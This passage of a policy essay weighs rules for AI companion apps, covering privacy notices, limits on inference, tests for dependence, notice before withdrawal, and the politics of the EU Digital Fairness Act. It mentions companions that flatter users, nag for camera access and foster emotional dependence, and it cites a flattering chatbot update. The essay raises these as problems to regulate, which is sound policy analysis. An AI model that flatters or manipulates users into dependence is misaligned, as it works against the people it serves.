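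They also doubt that reminding people a chatbot isn't human would do much. A useful notice would state the consequence, for example that the company will keep this picture for a year and train on it.

Privacy reminders make people more guarded, but researchers have mostly tested this within a single sitting. In Svirsky's repeated experiment, two thirds of the extra caution he measured at the height of the Cambridge Analytica scandal had gone about forty days later. This is only a rough guide to how long a reminder's effect lasts, because a news scandal is different from a notice inside an app. Repeating a notice might make its effect last longer, or people might start clicking it away.

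Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, fears the second outcome. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* describes how companies made cookie consent difficult to navigate, and how people's irritation then became an argument for weakening privacy law. Notices can also make people too careful.

### Offer an equal alternative

China already requires companies to offer an alternative to face scans. A similar rule for other features would let users turn down the risky part and keep the rest at the same price. It would help people who judge the risk correctly but have to accept it to get something else they want.

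The rule needs to protect users from nagging, since an AI companion could ask for camera access every evening until the user gave in. The Digital Fairness Act would ban repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision and deliberately making it complicated to refuse.

An "equally good" private option is easy to define for payments, because a QR code and a face scan both pay the bill. But a chatbot can't compliment a user's dress without seeing it, so the law could only require that the rest of the service stay as good. Companies may object to maintaining two versions, and could quietly let the private one get worse. A regulator could check by comparing the price, speed and features of the two.

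### Limit what companies infer

Chesterman (2026), in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, argues that privacy law concentrates on the data companies collect, although much of the value now lies in what AI systems infer. Chesterman would require companies to identify when their systems infer things such as emotional state, mental health, sexuality or political views. They would also have to show that the inference was necessary, be open about it, limit how long they kept it and give users control over it. According to IAPP's *Privacy by proxy*, Colorado already treats certain inferences as sensitive data and imposes duties to delete them, disclose them and limit what they are used for.

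An outright ban on inferring emotions would make little sense, because an AI companion has to recognise sadness to respond kindly. The harder problem is that a language model may answer a sad person differently without ever recording its guess about her mood, which leaves her nothing to see or delete. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* therefore argues that the law should govern the ability to draw inferences as well as the data.

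*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) addresses the broader objection that AI can infer "everything from everything" and so makes any list of sensitive categories pointless. Even if so, a law could still restrict what companies do with their guesses. To check compliance, an investigator could open two accounts that differ only in a few remarks hinting at depression, then compare the adverts, prices and messages each receives.

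### Test for dependence and flattery

The KIDS Act would require a company to assess a chatbot's risks before children could use it, monitor those risks afterwards, and avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains why such a risk is hard to test. A companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, tell him it missed him and invite him back the next time he feels misunderstood. Any harm comes from weeks of such messages, each of which looks kind on its own.

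Ordinary safety tests can miss the risk of dependence. In BEUC's tests, Replika gave the best responses to talk of violence, self-harm and the sexual exploitation of minors, but BEUC also considered it especially likely to foster dependence. BEUC recommends stricter duties for more immersive companions.

A better test would last for weeks, like Kirk and colleagues' trial. Companies could measure whether people increasingly want to return to a feature while enjoying it less. To test for sycophancy, they could check how often a model sides with users whom others judge to be in the wrong, as Cheng and colleagues did.

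Chesterman would also require companies to tell users whether a system is optimised for support, or for retention and advertising. If companies published the measures they use to decide on a launch, outsiders could see whether return visits are among them. But a company could publish a harmless-sounding measure such as user satisfaction, which flattery also raises, so auditors would need to see the results as well as the names of the measures.

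Even with good tests, a regulator must still prove that a design is unfair. *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, warns that proving manipulation in court takes years. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that the law would presume an addictive design unfair if it relied on emotional profiling or removed the cues that prompt people to stop.

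### Plan for the end

OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice when it finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. A rule could require companies to give several months' notice before they withdraw or greatly change an AI companion, let users export their conversations and memories, and refer struggling users to human help. The rule should also cover bankruptcy, when intimate records might pass to a buyer.

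Such a rule does little about why people adopt a feature, but it reduces what they lose when the feature ends. Some of the companion users whom Chiu and Foote interviewed worried about that loss. There is little evidence that support would ease it, because research has mostly recorded people's distress and not tried to relieve it.

A rule requiring companies to give notice before withdrawing a feature would need an exception for dangerous products, because it would have kept OpenAI's flattering April 2025 update running longer. Letting users export their data also has a drawback: they could move intimate details, including other people's, to a company that may protect them less well.

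### A companion that asks for the camera

A companion app might ask every morning to see the user through her phone's camera and compliment how she looks. The company could store the pictures, use them for training and adverts, and infer her mood and health from them.

Suppose that the compliments are worth 3 to her and that the true risk is 6, made up of 2 for leaks of stored pictures, 2 for training and adverts, 1 for inferences and 1 for growing dependence on the compliments. She thinks the risk is only 2, so under the earlier rule she values the camera at +1 and turns it on, although its true value to her is −3. The table assumes that each rule works as intended and applies on its own.

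| Rule | True risk | Does she use the camera? | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the data on the phone | 1 | Yes, though a smaller model's compliments are worth only 2.5 | +1.5 |
| Ban secondary use | 4 | Yes | −1 |
| Show the cost | 6 | Not at first, but yes once the notice fades | 0, then −3 |
| Offer an equal alternative | 6 | Yes, because she wants the compliments | −3 |
| Limit inferences | 5 | Yes | −2 |
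| Test for dependence | 5 | Yes | −2 |
| Plan for the end | 6 | Yes | −3 |

Keeping the data on the phone is the only rule that is enough on its own to make the camera worth using. Testing, limits on inferences and a ban on secondary use would together cut the risk to 2 and raise the camera's value to +1, even if the company still stored the pictures.

The notice raises her estimate of the risk from 2 to 4, and she declines. If two thirds of that increase wears off, her estimate falls to about 2.7 and she turns the camera on.

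The equal alternative would help a different user, one who values the companion's conversation at 6 and its compliments at 1, and correctly rates the camera's risk at 6. If the app won't work without the camera, she accepts it for a net gain of 1. If she can refuse the camera and keep the conversation, she gains 6.

Planning for how users will leave matters if the first user learns the true risk a year later. Staying is then worth −3 to her, but she stays if losing the companion would make leaving worth −4. If she can take her conversations with her and leaving is worth only −2, she leaves.

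The ranking depends on how much of the risk comes from each source. If dependence accounted for 4 of the 6 points, keeping the data on the phone would still leave the camera worth −1.5 to her, and testing would matter most.

### The main objections

People who enjoy a feature may resent a regulator who claims to know better. Paternalism is a weak objection to a rule that keeps data on the phone, because people can enjoy the feature almost as much as before. The objection is stronger against a ban on secondary uses of data, which would stop an adult from knowingly trading her data for a discount, and against limits on how warm a chatbot may be with adults.

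The Digital Fairness Act takes a mild approach to addictive features, under which companies would have to provide an off switch for autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some AI interactions. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and people's experience. She argues that enjoying a service is poor evidence that people want companies to continue testing ways to keep them using it longer than they intended. Optional controls can still help, as the daily time limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did.

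Strict rules could also take comfort away from lonely people. Browning, in *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, accepts that companions may reduce loneliness and anxiety, and Chesterman thinks AI may be especially valuable where services are scarce. In a survey he cites, 10% of Singaporean adults had used chatbots for emotional or mental health support. Trials so far suggest the relief is mostly brief, but it is still worth having, and limits on data would preserve most of it.

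Limits on memory are riskier. The KIDS Act would stop chatbots by default from reusing what a child said in earlier conversations. Roeingh points out that a chatbot without that memory could miss that the child talked about suicide the night before. The proposal therefore makes an exception for safety, but the company would have to store the conversation to use that exception.

Testing could favour large companies. Kirk and colleagues' main trial involved 2,028 people, each talking for up to ten minutes on twenty days, or at most 6,760 hours in total. Paying them £13 an hour would cost about £88,000, which OpenAI could easily afford but a start-up perhaps could not. The KIDS Act exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring after release, but dependence would show up then, and a small team can run an app with many users. Regulators could instead pay for shared trials. Rules against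 storing data might save small companies money, since they would have less to protect.

Users might also move to unregulated apps, where they could face breaches like the one at My Lovely AI, which exposed explicit prompts. How many would leave probably depends on the rule. Few people would abandon a companion because it had stopped selling their data, but some might if a rule made it cold or forgetful.

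### When people defend what they love

In the Commission's public consultation, 72% of respondents wanted new binding EU rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Among those who supported action on addictive design, Domínguez de Olazábal reports, 58% wanted people to have to opt in to such features. As in the Sina poll on face payment, respondents chose to take part, so these shares may not represent the public. People can also favour a rule in general but oppose it when it removes a feature they use, as the protests over GPT-4o suggest.

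Politicians therefore have a reason to prefer the off switch, which takes nothing away from anyone. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) quotes the commissioner responsible, Michael McGrath, promising "more choice and control". It also quotes critics who said the Commission "chose to bow to the tech bros". BHRRC's *EU major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts* reports the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that companies were lobbying to weaken or stop the act. It adds that in early 2025 officials were still considering turning such features off by default.

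Different rules are likely to draw opposition from different people. Companies have the most to lose from a ban on secondary use, and users would hardly notice it. Limits on flattery or memory could anger both. People whom a rule saves from a leak will never know it, so they have no reason to campaign for the rule, while users whose AI companion changes overnight know what they have lost. Rules that a company must meet before launch avoid part of this problem, because nobody has yet grown attached to the feature.
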